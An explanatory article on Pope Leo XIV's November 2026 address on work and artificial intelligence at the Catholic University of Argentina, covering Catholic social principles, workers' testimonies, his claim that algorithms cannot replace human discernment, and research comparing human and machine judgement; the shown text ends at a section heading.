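# Pope Leo XIV's November 2026 address on AI and work at the Catholic University of Argentina

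## Catholic teaching on work and the Pope's visit to Argentina

On 9 November 2026, Pope Leo XIV met workers, employers, trade unionists and members of social movements at the Pontifical Catholic University of Argentina in Buenos Aires. He spoke for about 15 minutes, warning that artificial intelligence and unregulated automation can endanger jobs, and said that "the algorithm cannot replace human discernment". Catholics use "discernment" to mean the judgement of conscience by which a person weighs what is right in a particular case.

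Most of the address explains Catholic social teaching, the body of papal and church documents on economic and political life, and only a short passage is about AI. The teaching is usually dated to an 1891 encyclical, a formal letter in which a pope sets out teaching for the whole church and often for the wider public. The Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress, in *Papst an Gewerkschafter und Unternehmer*, called the address a *Grundsatzrede*, a speech on basic principles, and put the audience at about a thousand. The Pope's remarks on algorithms and his requests to governments, companies and unions are all based on those principles.

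### The Pope and the journey

Leo XIV, born Robert Francis Prevost in Chicago, was 71 at the time of the visit and is the first pope from the United States. He belongs to the Augustinians, a Catholic religious order that he led from Rome between 2001 and 2013. He spent much of the rest of his working life in Peru, as a missionary from 1985 and later as bishop of the northern city of Chiclayo, and he holds both Peruvian and American citizenship. The cardinals elected him on 8 May 2025, after Pope Francis died.

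Two days later he explained his choice of name to them. He said he had several reasons, but mainly he was thinking of Leo XIII, pope from 1878 to 1903, who had addressed the condition of workers during the first great industrial revolution in the encyclical *Rerum novarum*. He said the church now faced another industrial revolution, and that developments in AI raised new problems for human dignity, justice and labour. He signed his own first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after *Rerum novarum*. Its opening pages carry the heading "the *res novae* of our time", a reference to the "new things" of Leo XIII's Latin title. Fundación Jaime Guzmán (2026), a Chilean foundation, extended the comparison by setting the digital revolution and powerful transnational companies beside the industrial revolution and the rise of liberalism that Leo XIII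 had faced. The Pope had mentioned neither the companies nor liberalism when he explained his name.

Leo XIV came to Buenos Aires during a journey to Uruguay, Argentina and Peru from 6 to 17 November. On Sunday 8 November, his first day in Argentina, he addressed government and church representatives, with President Javier Milei present. On Monday he celebrated Mass in the city's Palermo district. *El mensaje del papa León XIV en la UCA* (Lejtman, 2026) put the crowd at more than 2 million. He then met people who had suffered sexual abuse in the Catholic Church, which made him late for his address at the university. The day ended with an ecumenical and interreligious meeting. On Tuesday he said Mass in Córdoba, on the grounds of the military aviation school.

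Leo XIV was the first pope to visit Argentina since John Paul II in 1987. Francis, born Jorge Mario Bergoglio in Buenos Aires and its archbishop until 2013, never returned during his twelve years as pope. Leo drew on Francis's teaching in several passages of his address at the university.

### Five principles

At the end of the address, Leo left his listeners five principles that predate computers: human dignity, the common good, the universal destination of goods, solidarity and subsidiarity. He presented them as "a task to be undertaken", in the English wording quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo*.

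Leo XIV called human dignity the first and most fundamental principle, meaning that a person's worth does not depend on output, pay or usefulness to others. In the official text, *Viaggio Apostolico in Argentina* (2026), he argued that people put all their abilities into their work, and that work should in turn help them develop fully. He also argued that the human being is the author, centre and purpose of economic life, so the economy has to serve people rather than be served by them. A warehouse that dismisses a packer the week her speed drops, without asking whether she is ill, treats her as if she existed to serve the economy.

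He applied the same idea to unemployment. According to *León XIV* (2026), a Vatican News report published in El Pregonero, he said that taking away someone's work not only denies them an income but gravely wounds their dignity, cancels their ability to contribute to society and ends in exclusion. If he is right, a government that replaced the wages of people who lost their jobs to machines would repair only part of the harm. *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?*, by Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998), supports this with German survey data, in which unemployment lowered people's satisfaction with life by much more than the lost income could explain. However, that finding comes from a society in which most adults are expected to have a job, and it may not hold in one where few do.

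The common good is the set of social conditions that allow people, singly and in groups, to live full lives. This is a stricter test of progress than a rise in average well-being. Leo XIV quoted *Magnifica humanitas* to the effect that progress is not real if it makes some people better off by degrading ecosystems, shifting burdens onto the most vulnerable communities or endangering the lives of future generations. For example, a tannery that pays its staff well but dumps its waste into the river its neighbours drink from fails the test.

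The "universal destination of goods" is the Catholic belief that God meant the earth and what it yields for everyone's use. On this view, private property is a legitimate way of arranging that use, but it does not free owners from their obligations to others. A farmer may own a field, for example, but may not fence off the only well that the harvest workers can drink from. Leo XIV said that the church recognises and defends the right to own property. According to Kathpress, he tied that right to a duty to remove structural inequalities and take responsibility for future generations.

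Solidarity is a firm commitment to the good of other people, including people one will never meet. The Pope asked for it to be "effective", meaning visible in what people do. For example, bus drivers on permanent contracts practise solidarity when they refuse to agree a pay deal until the company gives its subcontracted cleaners sick pay too.

Subsidiarity is the principle that larger bodies such as the state should support smaller ones and do only what those cannot do themselves. If a cooperative of waste pickers runs its own sorting plant, the city should help it buy the trucks it cannot afford rather than take over the plant. Leo XIV discussed subsidiarity at greater length than any other principle except dignity. He said the state does not have to do everything itself and should encourage what families, local authorities, social groups and movements already do. He also said it keeps its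 power to regulate for the common good and takes on the tasks that smaller associations cannot perform. People who want a small state tend to quote the first point, while those who want an active state tend to quote the second.

He also applied the principle of subsidiarity to companies. According to El Pregonero, he said that neither the state nor large corporations should absorb the initiatives and abilities of local communities and of the groups that stand between the individual and the state. Earlier popes who wrote about subsidiarity were mostly concerned with government. The broader version matters for technology because a software supplier on another continent may be the body most likely to take over how a small firm or cooperative works.

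The principles can conflict. When a government raises taxes to retrain displaced workers, it acts out of solidarity, but a critic can object on grounds of subsidiarity that the workers' own unions and trade associations would have run the courses better. Benedict XVI, Francis's predecessor, insisted in the encyclical *Caritas in veritate* (2009) that the two principles belong together, because subsidiarity without solidarity leaves each group to look after itself, and solidarity without subsidiarity becomes welfare that humiliates the people it helps. This teaching rules out the extremes but leaves open how high the taxes should be and who should run the courses, so Catholics who accept all five principles can still vote for opposing parties.

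### Three older encyclicals

Leo XIV presented all of this as existing church teaching. He acknowledged that his sentence about the economy serving the person might sound theoretical, but said the idea had been central to the church's thinking since Leo XIII, the author of *Rerum novarum*. He also adopted Leo XIII's aim of harmony between employers and workers and an end to workplace conflict.

Leo XIV relied more heavily on *Laborem exercens*, the encyclical on human work that John Paul II issued in September 1981. John Paul II wrote that human beings, made in the image of God, share through their work in the activity of the Creator and, within the limits of their abilities, continue to develop and complete what God made. In the Spanish text in Perfil's *El discurso completo del Papa ante empresarios* (2026), Leo XIV immediately concluded from this that work is not an instrument of conflict,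 but helps to build society through what everyone contributes.

This is a large step, because employers and employees disagree about wages and hours whatever either side believes about creation, and the people in the hall knew it. The Argentine business site iProfesional, in *León XIV en la UCA* (2026), described the purpose of the meeting as dialogue between sectors that have historically opposed each other. Leo XIV's sentence makes better sense as a claim about what work is for than as a description of Argentine workplaces. A few lines later, he said that where the dominion of a few is the law, work becomes exploitation and employers value workers only for their efficiency.

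The premise from *Laborem exercens* is also religious, and a listener who does not believe in a Creator has no reason to accept it. Much of what follows from it can be defended on secular grounds. Immanuel Kant argued from philosophy alone that one must never treat a person merely as a means, and an atheist trade unionist could derive from this most of what Leo XIV said about dignity. The idea that work completes creation is harder to replace, because it gives ordinary labour, including labour that a machine could do faster, a meaning that does not depend on its market price.

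Leo XIV took the idea of integral ecology from Francis's *Laudato si'* (2015), an encyclical on the environment. Integral ecology treats damage to nature and injustice between people as parts of one problem. Leo used it to say that work contributes to the responsible care of creation, and that technical development has to respect the rhythms of nature and the limits of ecosystems. He cited paragraph 11, where Francis reflects on Saint Francis of Assisi and does not discuss employment. Francis makes the link to labour much later in the encyclical, so the citation supports Leo's general outlook more than his claim about work.

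### What authority the address has

Papal statements carry different degrees of authority. The most authoritative is the solemn definition of a doctrine, which Catholics hold to be infallible. Popes almost never issue one; the last, in 1950, defined the Assumption of Mary. Encyclicals are among the most authoritative forms of a pope's ordinary teaching, and a speech to a particular audience ranks well below them.

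In *Lumen gentium* (1964), the bishops at the Second Vatican Council, the worldwide assembly of 1962 to 1965, asked Catholics to respect a pope's ordinary teaching according to his evident intention. They named three signs of that intention: the kind of document, how often he repeats the point, and how he phrases it. A university address is a kind of document that carries little weight, but parts of this one carry a good deal because they repeat the five principles, which run through more than a century of encyclicals. Leo XIV had also said the day before, in front of Milei, that the economy must serve people, which started an argument in Argentina.

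The distinction between moral principles and factual judgements matters more for what he said about AI. "The economy should serve the person" is a moral principle, whereas "AI and unregulated automation can put many jobs at risk" is a judgement about the world, and a pope has no special means of knowing whether it is true. The Vatican's doctrinal office acknowledged in *Donum veritatis*, its 1990 instruction on the work of theologians, that church documents on matters of practical judgement have not always been free of shortcomings. A Catholic economist can say the danger to jobs is exaggerated without contradicting doctrine, and the way to settle the disagreement is to look at employment data.

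The address has no binding force outside the church. Under article 2 of the constitution, Argentina's federal government supports Catholic worship, but papal teaching is not a source of Argentine law. Congress, the courts, the ministries, companies and unions have no legal duty to follow the address. A Catholic employer who heard it may feel obliged in conscience to change how she uses software to manage her staff, but labour inspectors cannot fine her for failing to do so.

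## The meeting at the university and the five testimonies

The address is not legally binding, so its effect depends on what its listeners do next, and the organisers chose the audience with that in mind. According to Perfil's *Empleo, salarios y dignidad* (2026), the Justice and Peace Commission of the Argentine bishops' conference wanted to bring the different sides of working life together and obtain concrete commitments from them after the Pope spoke. The event was officially called "Meeting with the world of work".

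### The audience

The university's campus, named after Pope Francis, is in Puerto Madero, a redeveloped dockland and one of the most expensive districts of Buenos Aires. El Litoral's *El papa León XIV ante el mundo del trabajo* (2026) places the meeting in the San Juan Pablo II auditorium of the San José building.

Representatives of the CGT (Confederación General del Trabajo), Argentina's main trade union confederation, attended, as did the Mesa de Enlace, the joint body of the country's four largest agricultural associations. Popular movements, which organise poor and informal workers through groups such as waste pickers' cooperatives and small farmers' associations, were also represented. Several of the country's best-known business figures were there too. La Arena's *Qué empresarios y sindicalistas estuvieron junto al Papa en la UCA* (2026) lists Martín Cabrales of the Argentine Industrial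 Union and the heads of the chambers of commerce and construction. Punto Biz's *En la UCA, el Papa le habló a una selección de empresarios* (2026) adds Marcos Bulgheroni of the oil company Pan American Energy, Javier Bolzico of the banks' association, and Daniel Hadad, the media owner who founded the news site Infobae.

Reports disagree about how many people came. Diario Junio's *En la UCA, León XIV reivindicó la justicia social* (2026) gives more than 700. Kathpress and El Litoral give about 1,000, as does *Papa León XIV en Argentina* by Ignacio de la Rosa, who travelled to Buenos Aires for the Mendoza newspaper Los Andes. La Arena reports about 600 invited guests. Part of the gap may come from the university's students and teachers, who were in the audience according to Kathpress but might not have been on a guest list.

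The Pope arrived late from his meeting with abuse survivors, by which time the hall had been full for more than an hour. Lejtman, in Infobae, compared the mood to a religious celebration. At one point the whole audience, including bankers and waste pickers, sang "Zamba para olvidarte", an Argentine folk song about trying to forget a lost love.

Bishop Dante Braida of La Rioja, who chairs the bishops' commission for social ministry, opened the meeting. He thanked the Pope for coming and asked that his words encourage every sector not to abandon the path of good. Perfil reports that he also told the Pope "Siéntase en casa" ("Make yourself at home"), but Lejtman attributes the greeting to Jorge García Cuerva, the archbishop of Buenos Aires and the university's grand chancellor. Both men probably spoke, since in the official Italian text the Pope greets the archbishop and the head of the commission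 and thanks them for their words.

### Five people describe their work

Five people then spoke about their lives and their work.

Juan Martín Allende, a lawyer and businessman from Buenos Aires, spoke first. Diario Panorama's *Del empresario a la cartonera* (2026) reports that he started his own projects seven years ago and now helps to lead a company in "regenerative" urban development, which aims to repair the land it builds on. The company works with 150 families, and he spoke of the satisfaction of solving people's real, practical problems. Most of what he said was about his faith. Minuto Uno's *Los cinco testimonios que escuchó León XIV en su encuentro* (2026) quotes him as saying that he received his faith as a child but learned that a person also has to confirm it. He had doubts during his hardest-working years, and they deepened after his youngest daughter, Serena, died in his and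 his wife's arms. More recently he has worked on climate change and environmental restoration, and he has advised mining companies and taken part in decisions about their impact. That work is delicate for a Catholic because Francis, in *Laudato si'*, cited pollution from gold and copper mining as an example of the local harm done by exports to rich countries. Allende also said that people mistake goodness for naivety, presumably referring to business life, but none of these accounts reports him asking for anything.

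Sabrina Sapone spoke for the unions. She is a lawyer and a delegate of AEFIP, which represents employees of the federal tax agency, and Perfil places her in Avellaneda, an industrial city just south of the capital. She described the uncertainty workers live with daily, and said that jobs, incomes and the well-being of families need defending. She said unions are there to confront injustice, but she also asked for a way forward based on listening and empathy. "We do not live to work," she told the Pope, adding that people work to live with dignity. Her own members have reason to feel uncertain, because in October 2024 Milei's government announced that it would replace the tax agency with a smaller one and cut about 3,000 posts.

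Verónica San Martín is a *cartonera*, a waste picker who collects and sells cardboard and other recyclables. A mother of four, she took up the work to survive. She now presides over Recicladores Unidos, a cooperative of more than 200 workers in La Plata, the capital of Buenos Aires province, and the neighbouring towns of Berisso and Ensenada. She read the Pope a letter in which she told her own story and said that waste pickers are persecuted in the street, where people often treat them as criminals and their carts and tools are seized. Perfil does not report who seizes them, but its verb, *secuestrar*, is the usual Argentine word for officials impounding goods, so she most likely meant the police or municipal inspectors. Without a cart, a waste picker can carry only a fraction of a day's cardboard to the buyer.

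San Martín said that besides recycling, the cooperative supports people recovering from addiction and people who need a new start after prison, two groups that few employers will hire. "We cartoneros are not rubbish," she said, adding that they are workers and that their work looks after "the Common Home", Francis's phrase for the earth in the subtitle of *Laudato si'*. She also recalled "social poets", his name for members of popular movements. She asked Leo for words of encouragement for those who earn their living on the streets each day, and said that she and her colleagues wanted to go on working and winning rights. Of the five testimonies, as the newspapers report them, hers is the only one with a complaint that a particular authority could resolve right away, by returning the carts.

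The fourth speaker, Soledad Cuellar, came from Pichanal in the northern province of Salta, about 1,500 kilometres from the auditorium. She is a peer supporter for people with drug or alcohol problems in the San Francisco mission, a community of the Ava Guaraní, an indigenous people. She said that behind every addiction there is a story, and that nobody gets out of it alone. She described the obstacles she had met as a woman and as an indigenous person, and spoke of other women in her community who are becoming economically independent. For her, work means earning one's bread and knowing that one is capable and has something to give. The Pope made much the same point about unemployment shortly afterwards. Cuellar's view came from supporting people who are trying to rebuild their lives, for whom a job may matter as proof that they can do something well, whatever it pays.

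Magalí Jojot, a teacher from Paraná in the province of Entre Ríos, spoke last. She asked how the economic system could be made to serve people, give workers social recognition and help them develop fully. She also warned that economic indicators do not always capture what people go through. This is a problem for anyone who judges an economy by its statistics, including those about AI. A national employment rate can hold steady while a town loses its main employer, or while people move from registered jobs to worse ones. But statistics are still needed to show how common these troubles are, because five testimonies chosen by the organisers cannot.

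Perfil and Diario Panorama both cover all five speakers, and neither reports any of them mentioning AI. Both newspapers selected from and paraphrased the testimonies, so they could have left out a passing remark. But the worries they reported were about pay, insecurity, confiscated carts, addiction and discrimination, all of which can exist without computers. If any of the five had reason to raise AI, it was probably Sapone, whose members process tax returns and other records, office work that AI can now partly take over.

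Cuellar's region has been through an earlier round of automation. Sugar companies in northern Salta used to hire Guaraní and other indigenous labourers to cut cane by hand, but replaced much of that labour with machines in the second half of the twentieth century. Neither newspaper reports her mentioning this, but it is a useful comparison for the Pope's warning because the people who lost that work had little say in the change and few other employers nearby.

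### The address in outline

The Pope spoke after the testimonies. Kathpress reports that later in the address he turned to popular movements before employers and unions, while El Pregonero reports the reverse order. The outline below follows El Pregonero where the two differ.

1. He greeted the audience and thanked those who had given testimonies or performed.
2. He compared work to music, which lifts the soul to God, and quoted John Paul II on work as a share in the Creator's activity.
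3. Work today, he said, has to face the ecological crisis as well as the laws of economics, and it turns into exploitation where a few people dominate.
4. He named human dignity as the first principle of Catholic social teaching and said that the economy must serve the person.
5. He called unemployment "a real tragedy" for those who suffer it.
6. He defended private property and attached social duties to it.
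7. He warned that AI and unregulated automation can put jobs at risk, and said that technology must always answer to ethics.
8. He asked public authorities to prevent this harm and to pursue stable policies for full employment and social inclusion.
9. Turning to business owners, he praised those who risk their own wealth to create jobs, told them not to make profit the only measure of success, and held up the Argentine businessman Enrique Shaw as an example.
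10. He called unions indispensable when they defend people who have no voice, and asked them to reach workers in insecure and informal jobs.
11. He praised waste pickers, small farmers and artisans for organising themselves, and recalled Francis's "three Ts", *tierra, techo y trabajo* (land, housing and work).
12. He acknowledged work that often goes unnoticed, such as housework, unpaid care for children in the poorest neighbourhoods and long days in the fields.
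13. He applied subsidiarity to large corporations as well as to the state.
14. He urged Argentines to overcome polarisation and build "social friendship" through justice and dialogue.
15. He left his listeners the five principles as a task, and asked them to build a "civilisation of love" together.

AI takes up one of the fifteen steps, or two counting the request to governments that follows from it. El Litoral quotes about 50 words in Spanish on the subject, perhaps half a minute of a speech that lasted a little over fifteen minutes. The press gave AI more prominence than the Pope did. The only subheading in El Litoral's article is about his warning on AI, and El Pregonero presents the effect of technology on jobs as one of the main challenges in the address. He may have been brief because he had published an encyclical on AI six months earlier.

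The audience interrupted the pope several times with applause. According to Kathpress, the applause was loud at the sentence about the economy serving the person, as it had been the day before. At the end, the audience stood to applaud him, and he received a traditional poncho with his papal coat of arms.

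## What he said about algorithms and human discernment

Leo XIV's short passage on AI has three steps.

He began by warning that AI and "unregulated automation" can put "so many jobs" at risk, in the Spanish that El Pregonero quotes. The industrial engineer Camila Velasco gives more of the sentence in Perfil's *El Papa León XIV le puso un límite al algoritmo* (2026), where he adds that they can become a real threat to integral human development, the church's term for the growth of the whole person rather than of income alone. He gave no figure or date and did not say whether AI is already eliminating jobs.

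The Spanish word for "unregulated" (*desregulada*, literally "deregulated") is singular, so it most naturally describes automation, not AI. A headline in the Peruvian business daily Gestión, *El papa advierte que la inteligencia artificial desregulada puede poner en riesgo* (2026), applies it to AI instead. Readers of that headline could conclude that regulated AI is harmless to jobs, which Leo did not say.

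Next he said that technology must always be subject to ethics. The Spanish *técnica* covers methods and procedures as well as machines, so the rule applies to a bonus scheme worked out on paper as much as to software. Ethics takes priority when the two conflict, so if a routing program delivers parcels faster by leaving drivers no time to use a toilet, the company has to change the routes.

Leo said that algorithms cannot replace "human discernment" or the "intrinsic value" of the worker's presence and effort. Velasco points out that Leo took a degree in mathematics at Villanova University in Pennsylvania in 1977, so he presumably understands what algorithms are.

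### Who decides, and what makes work valuable

In the sentence about the algorithm, Leo claims that people should make the decisions that call for discernment, and that work has a value that comes from a person's presence and effort, whatever it produces.

A company can respect one claim and ignore the other. If a car maker's human board thinks carefully and decides to replace the whole assembly line with robots, discernment stays in human hands, but the workers' presence and effort are lost. A delivery firm that employs thousands of riders but lets software set their shifts and fines keeps the workers' presence and effort without human discernment.

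The Pope's word for presence is *presencialidad*, which Spanish speakers have used since the pandemic mostly for attending in person rather than online. He was contrasting the worker with an algorithm, so he more likely meant that a human being is present in the work at all. If he had meant in-person attendance, a translator who works from home would be worth less than a colleague at the office. He had prepared for his point about human presence earlier in the address by saying, in Perfil's Spanish text, that John Paul II's view of work still holds even if the structure of work changes.

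The claim that effort has value in itself is harder to defend. A tractor spares a farmhand a great deal of effort, and few farmhands would want to go back to doing that work by hand. The Pope's defenders can answer that effort may be valuable even if more of it isn't always better. A parent's patience is valuable, for example, but nobody wishes for more tantrums. His claim is most convincing where presence is part of the service, as with a nurse who sits up with a dying patient, and least convincing for a clerk who copies invoice numbers and never meets a customer. Any intrinsic value in the clerk's job has to lie in what it does for her, such as giving her a skill to take pride in and colleagues to see. Those benefits are a better reason to find her other work than to keep her copying numbers.

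### What "cannot" means

Leo's claim about who decides can be read in two ways because the Spanish *no puede*, like the English "cannot", can express inability, as in "she cannot swim", or prohibition, as in "you cannot park here". He may have meant that algorithms are unable to discern, or that people must not let them take over, however capable they become.

The Vatican's Italian page links to the address in eight languages. The Pope also posted a short English version on X, which Open Magazine quotes in *Pope Leo XIV Warns Unregulated AI Puts Jobs and Workers' Dignity at Risk*. Kathpress gives a German wording and links to the Vatican's German text.

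| Language | Verb | What the algorithm cannot replace |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, in El Pregonero | *no puede* (is unable to, or must not) | human discernment; the intrinsic value of the worker's presence and effort |
| English post on X, in Open Magazine | "cannot" (is unable to, or must not) | human discernment; a worker's value |
| German, in Kathpress | *darf* (with the negative: must not) | human decisions; the value inherent in personal presence and human work |

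German has separate verbs for ability (*kann*) and permission (*darf*), so the translator had to choose between them and chose the prohibition. The nouns also differ. "Human decisions" is weaker than "discernment", because a manager can make a decision by tossing a coin. The English post omits presence and effort, so only a general tribute to workers remains.

The sentence just before it also favours "must not", since it is a rule about what technology should be subject to. This is not conclusive, because a pope who believed algorithms were unable to discern would have just as much reason to lay down a rule, given that people can hand decisions to a machine that is bad at making them.

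### What he had said in September and October

Leo XIV was already discussing algorithms and jobs together two months before his Buenos Aires address. At his general audience on 16 September, he warned against getting used to delegating to algorithms decisions that belong only to human conscience, according to ABC Color's *León XIV advierte del riesgo de delegar en la IA decisiones* (2026). He described the danger as a habit and faulted the people who delegate. Perfil's *El papa León XIV apoyó seis iniciativas para afrontar el impacto* (2026) reported the warning together with his support for an international agenda on automation that covers its effects on employment, care work and young people.

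He was more specific on 30 October, when he addressed participants in a meeting organised by the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology. InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) prints the speech. He said that the future of AI is not fixed, and that people have a responsibility to steer its uses, change them and sometimes refuse them. He preferred a reliable system that serves people to an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can properly foresee or control.

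Quoting his encyclical to support his view that machines cannot discern, he said that AI systems do not live through experiences, have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from within what love, work or responsibility mean. For this reason he opposed giving them rights or legal personality, which he said could leave an injured person facing "a faceless entity".

He then said that certain decisions must never be delegated. He mentioned people whose names go onto a list of suspects or into a border-control database, and who risk becoming mere data. He said decisions about human life, liberty and the use of force must always remain under effective human control. Antonio Martínez, a computer scientist, adds in Perfil's *El Papa también habla de algoritmos* (2026) that the Pope urged the states meeting in Geneva in November to ban lethal autonomous weapons.

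The October speech therefore contains both meanings of "cannot", one after the other. The prohibition does not depend on the inability, because a victim would still need someone to hold responsible even if the machine judged superbly. Leo XIV (2026) had made a similar point on 25 May, when he said, while discussing nuclear disarmament, that moral discernment and public control must accompany every great technical power. Warheads have no capacity for discernment, so he was plainly talking about the people in charge of them.

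In Buenos Aires he extended the idea to the workplace but made it vaguer. Hiring, pay and dismissal are not on the October list of life, liberty and force, and he did not say in November which decisions at work need a human being. He probably did not mean all of them, since software has planned bus timetables for decades without moral objection. He is much more likely to have meant dismissal, given his view that taking away someone's work gravely wounds their dignity.

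### Whether machines can judge

If "cannot" means that algorithms are unable to judge, recent forecasting results count against the claim. The news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. No AI had previously won the contest, in which people and machines put probabilities on future events.

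*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in the spring, but 20 points a year before that.

Forecasting takes judgement in the ordinary sense. A forecaster has to decide which facts matter, how far to rely on the past and how confident to be, often on a question nobody has asked before. Machines can weigh evidence as well as follow rules.

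Machines also do well at giving moral advice. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from the ethics columnist of The New York Times. The participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. They judged the advice by reading it, and nobody tested it in practice, but the result still makes it difficult to claim that only people can reason morally.

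The best reply is that discernment in the Catholic sense differs from forecasting and advising. A good forecaster can say that closing a branch gives a company a 70% chance of survival. Whether the owners owe the branch's staff another year is a different question. An election result shows whose forecast was right, but no later event will show who answered this question correctly. A human or artificial adviser can help with it, but somebody still has to make the decision and live with it. Velasco argues in Perfil that a machine answers quickly and sometimes well, but that a person still has to take responsibility for the consequences because the machine cannot.

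The reply works, but because it bases algorithms' inability to discern on what discernment is, no contest between people and machines could refute it. For the same reason, it can't show an employer which of them makes fewer mistakes. An employer could accept the reply completely and still ask why people should have the last word if they make more mistakes.

### Whether people judge any better

That question raises the main objection to reading "cannot" as "must not". People are often biased and inconsistent. Two managers can disagree about the same file, and one manager can rate the same work differently on different days. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) studied New York judges' decisions to jail or release defendants before trial. It estimated that an algorithm could reduce the number in jail by up to 42% with no increase in crime. If this estimate is right,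 insisting on human judgement keeps people in jail unnecessarily.

That estimate came from past records, and a later experiment in a working court had a different result. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment in randomly chosen cases. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, and the algorithm alone and a language model alone both did worse than the judge. The trial covered one county and used a simple scoring system and a language model older than those of late 2026, so the machines might do better in a repeat today. But it shows that nobody can assume an algorithm will decide better than a person without testing it on the task in question.

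An experiment on hiring suggests how to divide the work between AI and people. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by AI received 12% more job offers and were 17% more likely to be in the job a month later, and the transcripts of their interviews contained more relevant information. The Pope's sentence does not rule out having AI conduct the interviews while people decide whom to hire.

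His defenders can also deny that discernment means trusting one's instincts. Ignatius of Loyola, the sixteenth-century founder of the Jesuits, taught that to choose well, a person must first notice the attachments that bias the choice. A manager who follows that advice has to take her own bias seriously, and a ranking that disagrees with her may be the evidence she needs. This answers the objection about bias for conscientious people, but less well for the many who are careless. An auditor can run the same algorithm on ten thousand files and measure its bias, which nobody can do with a manager's mind. The case for keeping a person in charge therefore rests mostly on responsibility and only partly on accuracy.

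### A manager and a list of names

Suppose a call-centre company decides to cut 30 of its 200 posts. Its software scores every employee on calls per hour, customer ratings and days absent, then sends the manager the names of the 30 lowest scorers with a space for her signature. She reads the list for ten minutes and signs.

A human formally made the decision, but the ranking settled it, and there is evidence that this happens easily. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates with the help of simulated AI. Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they did too, up to 90% of the time. These were volunteers choosing among strangers. A manager who knows her staff might resist more, or less if head office wants a quick decision.

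Discernment would require the manager to find out what the score measures and what it leaves out. One woman on the list has long calls because her supervisor sends her the angriest customers. A man missed three weeks for chemotherapy. A third employee spends her mornings training newcomers, whose numbers look good partly thanks to her. None of this is in the data, and the manager learns it only by talking to these employees and their coworkers.

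She would also have to ask whether the company needs to dismiss 30 people, or could save as much through shorter hours and voluntary departures. She would have to examine her own motives too, because she may want to save a friend, or to leave the list unchanged because nobody will blame her for following the system.

She does not have to do this alone. The Catholic magazine Omnes quotes the encyclical's description of church social teaching as a support for "common discernment", which helps people recognise what serves the dignity of persons, the life of communities and the good of all. In a call centre, she could go through the criteria with the union delegate before anyone sees a name.

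Finally, she has to give each person a reason she is prepared to defend. "The system ranked you low" is not enough unless she has checked that the ranking is fair to that person. All of this assumes she has the time and authority to change the list. If head office allows no changes, her signature is a formality, and the duty to discern falls on whoever made that rule. Even after this discernment, she may still sign the same 30 names, but each person would know who decided and could argue with her.

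Some workers do not even have a manager who signs the decision. *Work without workers?*, from the Jesuits' secretariat for social justice and ecology (SJES), describes systems that assign tasks, monitor performance, adjust pay and end people's jobs without human judgement, as when a delivery driver's account is deactivated without explanation. A rule requiring a human signature would help the driver a little. "Effective human control", the Pope's phrase from October, would require more, because a manager with ten minutes and no power to alter the list controls very little. An article of Argentina's 2000 data protection law barred courts and public authorities from judging a person's conduct solely on the automated processing of personal data, but it did not cover private employers.

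### The passage in the headlines

Several newsrooms made these few sentences the main story. *El Papa sobre la IA*, from San Juan 8, a news site in western Argentina, took its headline from the words about the algorithm and quoted them correctly. India's Open Magazine also led with AI and described the remarks as directed at President Milei, although Leo did not mention him when he greeted the hall. The next day, La Nación, one of Argentina's largest newspapers, ran a separate article on the passage in its technology section, *Qué dijo el Papa León XIV sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026).

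The main political reports from Buenos Aires emphasised other topics. Moreno's (2026) *El Papa habló del "drama" del desempleo, reivindicó la justicia social*, also for La Nación, led with unemployment, social justice and the role of unions. Lejtman's headline in Infobae was about access to work, and AI appeared only in the summary beneath it. A likely explanation is that readers in Lima or Delhi care little about Argentine union politics, while AI interests people everywhere.

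Some headlines changed his words. *León XIV en la UCA* (2026), in El Ancasti, a newspaper in the northern province of Catamarca, quotes him as saying that the algorithm cannot replace "human ethics". The page is timed at 16:34, about an hour before Perfil published its full text, so the writer may have been working from the live broadcast. The Pope had just said that technology must be subject to ethics, and the writer may have run the two sentences together.

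Ethics can mean a set of rules, which a programmer can at least try to write into software, while discernment is what a person does when the rules do not settle the case. Martínez, in Perfil, uses "human judgement", also in quotation marks, which is closer but loses the religious sense and could lead readers to compare it with the forecasting results. *Papa Leone*, in the Italian Catholic weekly Famiglia Cristiana, departs furthest from the idea of discernment, quoting him as saying that the algorithm does not replace man. That is a claim about whether machines will take people's jobs, and he had just warned that they might.

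## What the encyclical Magnifica humanitas says about AI and work

In Buenos Aires, Leo XIV warned that people could lose their jobs to AI but did not say how. He had explained how in *Magnifica humanitas*, which he cited twice in the opening minutes of the address. He referred to paragraph 150, on the changing structure of work, and quoted from paragraph 84, on what counts as real progress.

Leo XIV presented the encyclical himself in the Vatican's New Synod Hall on 25 May 2026, ten days after signing it, according to the press office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Popes have usually left such launches to cardinals and invited experts. In his speech, *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), he gave special thanks to "Mr Olah", presumably Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Olah often says that developers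 grow neural networks rather than build them. Leo XIV makes nearly the same comparison in paragraph 98 of the encyclical, and adds that anyone who writes about AI risks quickly being out of date.

The encyclical covers work in paragraphs 148 to 169, in a chapter that also covers truth and freedom. Thomas Reese, a former editor of the Jesuit magazine America, was not surprised by these passages. In Redes Cristianas' *El Papa León XIV pide al gobierno que tome medidas*, he writes that Catholic social teaching has always stressed the protection of workers.

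### How AI changes work

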